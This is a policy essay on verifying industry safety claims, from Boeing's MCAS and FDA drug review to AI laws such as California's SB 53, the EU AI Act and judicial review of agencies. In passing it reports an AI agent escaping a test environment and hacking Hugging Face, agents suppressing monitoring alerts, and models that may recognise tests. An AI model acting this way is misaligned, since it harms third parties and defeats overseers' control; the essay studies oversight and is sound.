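Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and described it as new, that it had disclosed the system's extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS. But it found the record of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA,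 agreed to the plan.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review largely reconciles these accounts. It shows how an agency can have most of the relevant facts about a system and still not understand it. Boeing's information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other, and Boeing had not updated some certification documents when the design changed. The FAA wrote or received 88 "issue papers" on features of the plane, but none specifically addressed MCAS.

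The safety analysis also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately to counter MCAS if it activated by mistake. Federal guidance allowed four seconds for them to respond. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document, which it revised several times, but it never told the FAA, and no rule required it to. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA.

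On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A judge who asked only whether the FAA had followed its procedure would have found little to object to.

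### Too much delegation, or too little understanding?

The two main inquiries drew somewhat different lessons. The House committee's staff thought that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The international panel thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, and it put more weight on a shortage of experienced engineers in the FAA's Boeing office.

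The committee found cases in which the FAA had the expertise and did not use it, though more engineers would surely have helped. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected that the MAX's rudder cable was vulnerable if an engine broke apart. According to the committee, their managers approved the design without a persuasive answer to the objection, though managers may sometimes be right to overrule their experts. On Boeing's 787, FAA engineers rejected the removal of a lightning protection feature from the wings, and the agency reversed them a week later. By then Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without it.

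Delegates were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

Congress responded in December 2020 by keeping delegation but tightening it. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must now approve each delegate directly and appoint safety advisers to keep in touch with them. The act also has a section on disclosing safety-critical information. Elias (2021) adds in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that the act outlawed interference with delegates' work and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to delegate as much as it could.

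According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times after the crashes, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

The FAA has since tried a more careful way of restoring trust. Besides approving a design, it must certify that each finished aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. It stopped letting Boeing do this second job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the agency and the company took weekly turns, and in July 2026 the FAA handed the job back because both were reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Those findings are better evidence than a promise to improve. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and agreement about individual aircraft doesn't show that their shared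 design is safe, since every MAX with the original MCAS could have passed.

### Do safety cases work when someone reads them?

Britain built its offshore safety regime on the assumption that the regulator would read and challenge each company's safety case. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Since the 1990s the regulator has had to accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run a platform, and inspectors then go offshore to check whether the platform matches it.

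Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and with enough effort they can find some for almost any system. Leveson would instead have them look for ways the system could cause harm. The Nimrod fits her argument closely, since its reviewers started out believing it was safe.

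The 737 MAX had no safety case in the British sense, yet its engineers showed the same confirmation bias. In June 2016 one of them asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague doubted that it was, except that a pilot might fight the software and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure observed that this is exactly what happened on both flights that crashed. The colleague had described the accident without seeing it as a danger. Confirmation bias probably comes from having a product to defend, whatever form the safety paperwork takes.

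British regulators have two main answers to critics like Leveson. First, they argue that the company that creates a hazard knows most about it, and that a company that only has to follow detailed rules will stop thinking about safety once it has followed them. The Boeing 737 MAX supports this point, because it complied with the rules. Second, they expect a safety case to include unfavourable findings. In its guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a "balanced" case that sets out weaknesses and uncertainties as well as strengths, and inspectors can refuse one that does not.

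The disagreement is about whether a skeptical reader can correct a biased author. A reader can catch weaknesses that the document discloses, such as the Nimrod's open hazards, but is much less likely to catch a hazard the author never thought of or a failed test the author left out. British inspectors also visit the platform for this reason, which suggests that much of the benefit of a safety-case regime may come from the inspections.

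There is little evidence that safety-case regimes reduce accidents, as Leveson complained. Reported oil and gas leaks on British platforms have fallen since the 1990s, and Britain has had no second Piper Alpha. But Britain also moved offshore safety to a new regulator after 1988, and operators improved their equipment, which may also explain the improvement. Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. The United States had no such regime offshore when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, but Australia had one when it suffered a major blowout in 2009. American airlines achieved their excellent safety record without British-style safety cases.

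Disasters are also too rare for a good record to prove much. Suppose a country has one offshore disaster every 20 years on average, and then adopts a new regime that makes no difference. If disasters strike independently, the chance of getting through the next 20 years without one is about 37% (e⁻¹). The chance of a clean record falls to 5% (e⁻³) only after 60 years, and Britain has had fewer than 40 clean years since Piper Alpha. Britain's regime may well have prevented disasters, but its record is not strong evidence that it did.

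### Rerunning the company's numbers

The FDA lets food companies clear their own ingredients, but it treats drug companies very differently. Since 1962, a company has had to prove with well-controlled trials that a new drug works. The company runs the trials itself, but it tells the FDA about them beforehand and later hands over the data on individual patients. The agency's statisticians can then repeat the company's analysis or check whether a different one gives the same result.

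*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals never published 22 and published 11 in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

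Unlike that doctor, the FDA could check the analysis of each trial and knew how many trials there had been. An official reading a system card usually has neither advantage. If a developer ran an evaluation four times and reported only the most reassuring result, the official couldn't learn about the other three runs from the card.

Even with access to a company's data, statisticians cannot find a risk that a trial was too small or too short to show. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Statisticians may also miss invented data, which is why the FDA inspects trial sites. In a large safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, inspectors uncovered fraud by the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, and she went to prison.

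This kind of review is also slow and expensive. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a novel drug about ten months after accepting the application, and companies' fees pay for much of the work. The agency demands less of many medical devices, which can be sold because they resemble older ones.

### What separated the failures from the successes

The number of reviewers mattered less than whether someone outside the company had examined the evidence itself, with enough time and skill to understand it. The FDA's drug reviewers do this routinely. The Nimrod's safety case passed through three organizations, but QinetiQ never examined the evidence this way. The FAA, a large agency with decades of experience, reviewed the MAX but did so for an early version of MCAS at best.

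In both aircraft cases, the company already had evidence that should have stopped the approval. Boeing knew about the ten-second test, and BAE Systems knew how many hazards it had left open. A duty to hand over bad results would have helped more than further testing. A company can leave a bad result out of a safety case without writing anything false, so a regulator has to ask specifically for failed tests, abandoned analyses and internal objections.

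Regulators also need to be told when a design changes. The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual may have made a reasonable decision about the weaker version, but that version had already been replaced. The person who finds a problem also needs enough independence to act on it. Boeing employed the representatives who judged its designs, and FAA managers could overrule the agency's own engineers.

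These lessons come from a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about disasters and hardly any about the thousands of delegated approvals that turned out fine. The cases show how reliance on a company can fail, but not how often it does or whether closer checking across a whole industry would have been worthwhile.

### How far AI resembles these industries

Anthropic made the same kind of error as Boeing when it falsely assumed that its classifiers ran on all relevant traffic. As with Boeing's assumption about pilots, the analysis depended on it, and nobody had checked it against what really happened. AI developers also face commercial pressure to release quickly, and they change their products often. A ten-month review would be hard to fit in when a model like Mythos 5.1 has a successor within about two months.

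The biggest difference between aviation and AI is the accident record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Aviation regulators have decades of such figures, and investigators usually learn why a plane crashed, so bad assumptions are eventually discovered. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for AI-assisted biological attacks. Even if a developer has been right about every such risk so far, it has only predicted that rare events would not happen, and a developer with poor methods would have much the same record.

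Aircraft engineering is also more settled than AI development. Engineers knew long before the MAX that a critical system should not depend on a single sensor, so an independent expert who understood MCAS could have spotted the flaw from the design. AI developers have few such design rules, so an independent expert who reads everything a developer has written about a model may still not be able to tell whether it is safe. This weakens the case for deferring to developers, but it also means a regulator who does her own review will be less certain than an aircraft inspector.

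AI developers' safety findings should be easier to check than drug companies' in one respect. The FDA can rerun a drug company's analysis, but it can rarely afford to repeat the trial. An official with access to a model can repeat many of the developer's automated tests, change the prompts and add her own tests, often within days. Tests with human participants would take longer, and if the model can recognize tests, the results could mislead her as easily as they mislead the developer.

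A regulator could also adapt the FAA's method of taking turns with Boeing by having her staff and the developer's evaluate the same models separately, then compare results. If they kept agreeing on claims she could verify, such as how often a safeguard fails, she would have some reason to accept the developer's word on similar claims later. She would have much less reason to accept its word that a model could not help cause a catastrophe, because comparing test results cannot show that either team ran the right tests.

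## What developers must document today, and who checks it

No American official can examine an AI developer's data and refuse to approve its model, as the FDA can with a drug. Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to document how they manage severe risks, and the White House runs a review of new models that it calls voluntary. European Union officials have more power, since they can demand a developer's documents, test its model and fine the company.

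### California's four documents

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must produce:

- a safety framework, posted on its website, that describes its approach to ten topics, such as how it sets danger thresholds and protects its models from theft;
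- a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part (a system card that includes these will do);
- summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, which go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months;
- a report to the same office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident".

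A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

No official can reject a framework for being too lax. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer publishes no compliant document, but a document seems to comply if it describes the company's approach to each topic. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a developer that wrote that it seldom uses them would arguably meet this requirement. The attorney general can also act if a developer breaks its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives a company with strict rules more ways to violate its framework than a company with loose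 ones.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies verify what the companies say. The statute clearly gives companies this role, but its provisions for verification are more limited, because no section entitles an official to test a model. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the originals for five years.

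The result resembles the mandatory notice the US government has proposed for food ingredients, because a developer can release its model without waiting for an answer.

### What a false statement costs

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty section covers only large developers, so the ban applies to smaller frontier developers but carries no fine for them.

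The law excuses a developer if its statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer therefore still violates the law if it honestly makes a claim that no careful company would have made, or if it makes a plausible claim that it knows to be false. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

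Anthropic's contractor gap shows how the exception might work. Suppose the attorney general treated the February 2026 report's mistaken assumption about where the classifiers ran as a false statement about how Anthropic manages risk. Nothing suggests the company knew the statement was false, so the dispute would be over whether Anthropic acted reasonably in not checking. The statute does not specify who must prove reasonableness. Courts usually put that burden on the party relying on an exception, here the developer.

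Many safety claims are too vague for this kind of case. "The classifiers run on all traffic" is either true or false, but a risk rating of "very low but not negligible" would probably be hard to prove false without evidence that insiders had privately put the risk much higher. The ban is therefore most useful against plain factual claims, and it may lead cautious company lawyers to prefer adjectives to numbers.

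The attorney general also has to find out that a claim is false, most likely from someone inside the company. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. With similar protection, the Boeing delegates who knew about the ten-second simulator test might have reported it. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, and contractors were the people using Anthropic's unfiltered platforms.

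### New York adds an office, Illinois an auditor

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that align it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws require much the same documents, and their bans on false statements and good-faith exceptions are also much the same. But the amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, is stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

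The bigger difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office receives the confidential summaries and incident reports and can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. It probably could not use that power to reject a weak framework. A separate bill that the New York State Senate received in May 2026 would order the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, which suggests that the RAISE Act does not already do so.

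New York's legislature had at first required outside audits too, but dropped them after months of negotiation in which the industry had strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor take effect a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The penalties match New York's.

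Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier models and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

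The audit seems to cover more than whether companies meet their own standards, which is how NYU Stern's center describes it. The auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the act, including its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a safety claim was materially false would therefore have to report it, unless the good-faith exception applied. It is unclear how thoroughly auditors will check safety claims. They could read the ban as a reason to rerun some of the developer's tests, or they could ask a manager whether the published claims are accurate and record the answer.

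An audit of internal controls might well have caught the contractor gap. But a developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between audits. State officials also see less than the auditor does, because the developer sends them a redacted copy of the report and the act gives them no clear right to the full one.

### The federal threat to these laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI and opposes some state laws. In January 2026, the attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* set up a group to challenge those laws in court. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out that the executive order behind the group did not itself displace any state law, so each law stands until somebody challenges it successfully or Congress overrides it.

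In April the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The law was the only state AI law singled out in the president's order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado had repealed it by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). It was a different kind of law from SB 53 and similar laws, which do not regulate the content of a model's answers.

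Congress is the more serious threat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development. California's legislators foresaw this possibility, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The first big incident fell outside SB 53

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake.

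The statute's definitions may explain why. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, in some cases because legislators narrowed the definition to events that cause actual harm. The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets that standard, when it decides whether it has anything to report.

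California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued, alleging that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost it far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. OpenAI answers that he has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

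Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. He cites its October disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Officials depend on such disclosures. If they are used mainly in lawsuits, developers may disclose less where the law doesn't require it.

### Washington's voluntary review

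The federal review grew out of a dispute within the administration. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an order that would have invited developers to show the government new models up to 90 days before release. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, attributed the cancellation to objections from Silicon Valley. On June 2 Trump signed a similar order, under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Agencies were to design a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models qualify. That test does not cover claims about biological weapons, such as Anthropic's.

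Officials started reviewing models before they had finished the rules. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The agencies reportedly completed their framework in early August and kept it secret.

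*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme, which Congress never voted for, is voluntary in name only. The government sets a standard, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may have the model, as a licensing agency does. Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and every other developer could see what might happen to a company that refused a request.

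David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had fought the earlier draft, defended the order by pointing to the same disclaimer and arguing that a 30-day window lets companies take part without delaying their releases. The public's 12-day wait for GPT-5.6 counts against that defense. The think tank infers from the order of events that OpenAI gave in to a threat, but OpenAI has described only a request. The think tank also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The evidence supports the narrower claim that federal officials decided when the public could use at least one major model, without a statute specifying what they should look for.

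The secrecy matters as much as the lack of a statute, because outsiders cannot learn whether the reviewers tested OpenAI's claims or took them on trust. When a company agrees to a request, courts also have no formal decision to review. The think tank proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on models but require disclosure and access to the courts. Bills before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would give federal oversight a statutory basis.

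### Europe can open the model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out these duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

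Under the safety chapter, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. This is closer to a safety case than anything American law requires. The developer must also include any available reports from independent evaluators. It has to bring in such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

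The Code also lets officials check evaluation scores against samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. If the developer had misgraded one answer in ten, five random samples would include a misgraded answer only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so the rule is valuable mainly because the office can ask for more.

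The developer does not have to wait for approval after sending the report, but the AI Office can demand further documents. If those are insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary and help from independent experts. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

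Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first false statement in any of the three states. The Commission can fine a developer for, among other things, giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request or refusing access to a model. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that makes an honest mistake despite taking care should avoid a fine, as it would in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers, since its competition cases often take years.

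Following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but it is not conclusive proof. Developers may rely on a code of practice in this way until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers unless the Commission shows otherwise. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

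The presumption is a form of deference to the committee that wrote the standard, not to the developer. Company engineers often sit on these committees, however, so a committee can have little independence from developers. The presumption also covers only the legal duties. A developer could follow an approved method for testing biological risk exactly and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model.

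### Who would do the checking

Legal powers are of little use to an office that can't interpret what it receives. In California, developers' confidential summaries go to an agency that mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The Carnegie report treats how to sort incident reports as an open question and argues that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. New York's financial regulator has long supervised complicated companies, but not AI developers. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, while California's SB 53 has no such charge.

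The careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report also illustrate how hard it is to keep expertise in government. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they were responsible for the whole AI Act, and only some of them work on the safety of the largest models. The federal review may have the best technical help because the National Security Agency appears to be central to it, but that agency is also the least likely to publish its findings.

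### Which regimes test the claim itself

In California and New York, officials mostly check that a developer has made its safety claims and kept to its framework. They examine whether the claims are true only if something prompts an investigation. An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer did what it promised and may also have to check whether its claims are true. The federal reviewers can test a model's hacking ability directly if the company agrees. The AI Office can test almost any claim about a model's systemic risks, but it has to choose which are worth the effort. None of these regimes requires an official to verify a developer's safety claim before the model's public release.

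| Regime | Publication | Adequacy review | Access to the model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework; report with each model | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Framework; report with each model | None, though the new office can write rules | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Framework; report with each model; redacted audit report | The auditor checks compliance but cannot demand a stricter framework | The auditor gets the materials it reasonably needs | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
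| US voluntary review (since June 2026) | None; the review framework is secret | Officials apply an unpublished standard, which covers hacking ability | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, if the developer agrees | None in the order, but the government has used export controls |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice (fines since August 2026) | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only where needed | The AI Office can find the measures inadequate | The AI Office can test the model and see its source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

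## How courts review an agency's technical judgment

When an official decides whether a model is safe enough, the losing side may well sue. American judges have two competing habits in such cases. They defer to agencies' predictions about difficult science, and they throw out decisions that an agency has not properly explained. The U.S. Supreme Court issued its leading opinion on the first habit on June 6, 1983, and on the second on June 24.

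### Waste that would never leak

The opinion on deference, *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC*, concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Before licensing a power plant, the Commission had to weigh its environmental effects, including those of storing its waste more or less permanently. It told its licensing boards to assume that no waste would escape once the storage site was sealed. Nobody had built such a site or chosen a place for it, and the Commission called the evidence that it would find a suitable place "tentative but favorable". An appeals court struck down the assumption because it kept uncertainty about storage from ever affecting a licensing decision. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

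Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons for upholding the assumption. First, it had a limited purpose, since other programs would choose the site and the technology. Second, it was one figure in an otherwise pessimistic table, which assumed, for example, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. Third, the Commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

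The opinion is best known for its line about the frontiers of science, but the Commission had also done a lot to earn deference. It had published the main uncertainties, and its staff had modeled how the storage might fail, estimating that a meteor large enough to damage it would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years. No one in the case seriously disputed that the waste would probably stay put. A developer's claim that its model can't help design a new weapon is the kind of prediction O'Connor had in mind, but it is usually disputed and is rarely one cautious figure among many.

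The Court gave agencies more latitude in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had published an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages and then approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, vacated the approval because the study did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining that the railroad would bring. The Supreme Court reversed. Five justices held that judges owe "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, and three others reached the same result on narrower grounds. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one.

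The environmental statute in *Seven County* requires an agency to study harm but not to prevent it, so a gap in the study need not undo the decision. A statute that barred developers from releasing a model until an official found it safe would be different, because its purpose would be to require that finding. Agencies will cite *Seven County* anyway, and some judges will probably accept the comparison.

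### Airbags, foam and smog

The opinion on scrutiny, *State Farm*, is the usual starting point for hard-look review. The federal auto safety agency had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most of them planned to use belts that owners could detach, so in 1981 the agency dropped the whole requirement, on the ground that people would detach them. The U.S. Supreme Court found this arbitrary. The agency still believed that airbags worked, yet it had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. According to the Court, a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

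- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
- reached a result too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

The Court split 5–4 on the seatbelts. The agency had field studies in which automatic belts more than doubled seatbelt use, but it doubted that the results would carry over to ordinary drivers. The majority left that judgment to the agency and accepted that an agency may act when the data don't settle the matter. But the agency could not justify its decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty." It had overlooked that a detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, while a driver has to buckle a manual belt on every trip. This argument probably worked because a judge can follow it without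 knowing any engineering.

Judges occasionally go further into the science. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down a ban on a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde. The Commission had fed a computer model one study of nasal cancer in rats and formaldehyde readings from 1,164 insulated homes. The model estimated that living in such a home for nine years added a cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million. But many of the homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam, so they were a poor guide to the average home. The court also thought it bad science to base such a precise estimate on a single experiment with about 240 rats. Eleven studies of some 10,000 exposed workers had found no significant excess of cancers, although the Commission objected that the studies were small and did not account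 for how much formaldehyde the workers had breathed.

The Commission asked for a rehearing, saying the court had made significant factual and legal errors, but the ban was not reinstated. The judges were right to criticize the evidence from homes. Their objection to the rat study was weaker, since toxicologists often have to work from a single high-dose animal study, and 240 animals is a large group by their standards. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen. That doesn't show that the risk estimate of 51 in a million was correct, since it was only an upper bound.

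*Gulf South* is an unusually aggressive decision. The statute required "substantial evidence", which the Fifth Circuit took to mean closer scrutiny than arbitrary-and-capricious review. But the court accepted that the foam appreciably raised formaldehyde levels, and objected mostly to the Commission's use of imprecise data in what the court called an exacting risk model. An agency that adopted a developer's estimate of one catastrophe in ten million years would be open to the same objection.

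The Supreme Court applied the *State Farm* tests in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written a plan to cut smog-forming pollution from 23 states, based on which controls were cost-effective. Litigation then took 12 of the states out of the plan. Industry groups and several states argued that the agency had never explained why the same limits made sense for the 11 that remained. Five justices thought this argument would probably succeed and suspended the plan. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the limits seemed to depend on what equipment each type of plant could install, not on how many states took part. She may well have been right about the engineering, but the majority faulted the agency for not giving that explanation itself.

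An agency must also give its reasons when it makes the decision. In *State Farm*, lawyers defending the agency's decision offered reasons for rejecting airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The Court refused to consider these because the agency had not given them. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), in which the Court would not uphold an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission on grounds the Commission had not relied on. Losing under this rule often only delays the agency's decision. After the 1943 ruling, the Commission reached the same result for reasons of its own, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

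### Should judges learn the science?

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), judges argued openly about their own competence to assess scientific evidence. The EPA had ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline, based on disputed evidence that exhaust fumes were harming city children and some adults. A three-judge D.C. Circuit panel reviewed the studies and rejected the rule 2–1, but the full court upheld it 5–4. Two judges in that majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, wrote separate opinions disagreeing about how the court should have reviewed the evidence.

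Bazelon thought it was dangerous for "technically illiterate" judges to weigh scientific studies, because judges on either side could make simplistic arguments that sounded plausible. He wanted courts to focus on procedure and make the agency lay out its evidence and reasoning clearly, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes that judges would miss.

Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. A judge had to learn enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning was irrational, as judges already did in patent cases, but didn't have to become an expert. He thought no review would be better than a charade in which judges approved decisions they had not understood.

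Bazelon's pessimism has some merit. When the Supreme Court first released *Ohio v. EPA*, the majority opinion repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides, the pollutants in the case. The error didn't affect the reasoning, and the Court corrected it. But Bazelon's remedy depends on outside scientists being able to see the evidence. When the risk is biological weapons, neither the developer nor the agency can publish some of the most important test material, so those scientists may have little to examine.

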